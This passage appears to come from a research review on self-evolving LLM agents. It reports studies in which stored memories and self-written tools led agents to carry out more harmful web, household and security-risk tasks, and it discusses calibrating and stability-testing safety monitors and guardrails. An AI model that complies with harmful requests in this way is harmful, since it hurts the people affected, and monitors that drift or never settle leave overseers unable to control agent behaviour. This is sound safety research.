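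Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect in seven models, even though the stored experience came only from harmless tasks. With GPT-4o, the share of harmful web requests the agent carried out rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the share was 38%, so the increase came from the content of the memories rather than the length of the prompt. Most of the memories described how to get things done, and few described when to refuse.

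When the agents kept adding memories during operation, the share of harmful household requests they carried out rose quickly and then levelled off above its starting value. Engineers who saw only the flat part of the curve might conclude that the system was ready for calibration, without noticing that it had become less safe. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

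Agents that write their own tools can carry a flaw from one task to another. Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to create a tool, while the second had a security risk. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. Sometimes the tool itself was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The experiment didn't include agents that started the second task without a stored tool, so it doesn't show how much of the risk came from reuse.

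*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the growth of such tool collections as a "capability ratchet", because a dangerous tool tends to stay if it proves useful. Memory can have the same problem. According to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), an error in a fixed memory affects a single retrieval, but errors in a memory that the agent rewrites persist and accumulate. The paper recommends separating control over the memory from the process that updates it. This separation also lets engineers log each change and recalibrate the monitor before the change takes effect.

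### Testing a monitor for stability

No one appears to have published a test of whether a monitor for language-model agents is performatively stable. Such a test would deploy the monitor, refit it on the runs recorded while it was active, and repeat until its probabilities stopped changing or clearly failed to settle. Ray's paired runs compare behaviour with and without a gate, but they don't refit the gate on the results.

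The test should be much easier to run on software than in traffic. Engineers can copy a whole computer system, including its files and the agent's memory, start every round from the same snapshot, and run different monitors on identical copies. To measure effects that build up over time, they would let the files and memories carry over from one run to the next. This approach leaves out the people and outside services that the agent deals with, because engineers can't copy them.

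The closest theoretical proposal is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which uses an AI predictor as a guardrail to reject outputs whose estimated risk is too high. Its consistency condition for predictions that influence events requires a released prediction to match the predictor's own estimate after accounting for the effect of the release. For example, a price forecast should match the price after traders have reacted to it. This is close to performative stability, but the predictor has to foresee the reaction instead of learning it from repeated deployments. Sometimes no prediction can meet the condition, as with the earlier alarm that never settles. The proposal allows for releasing no prediction, but the operator would then need another rule for deciding whether to step in.
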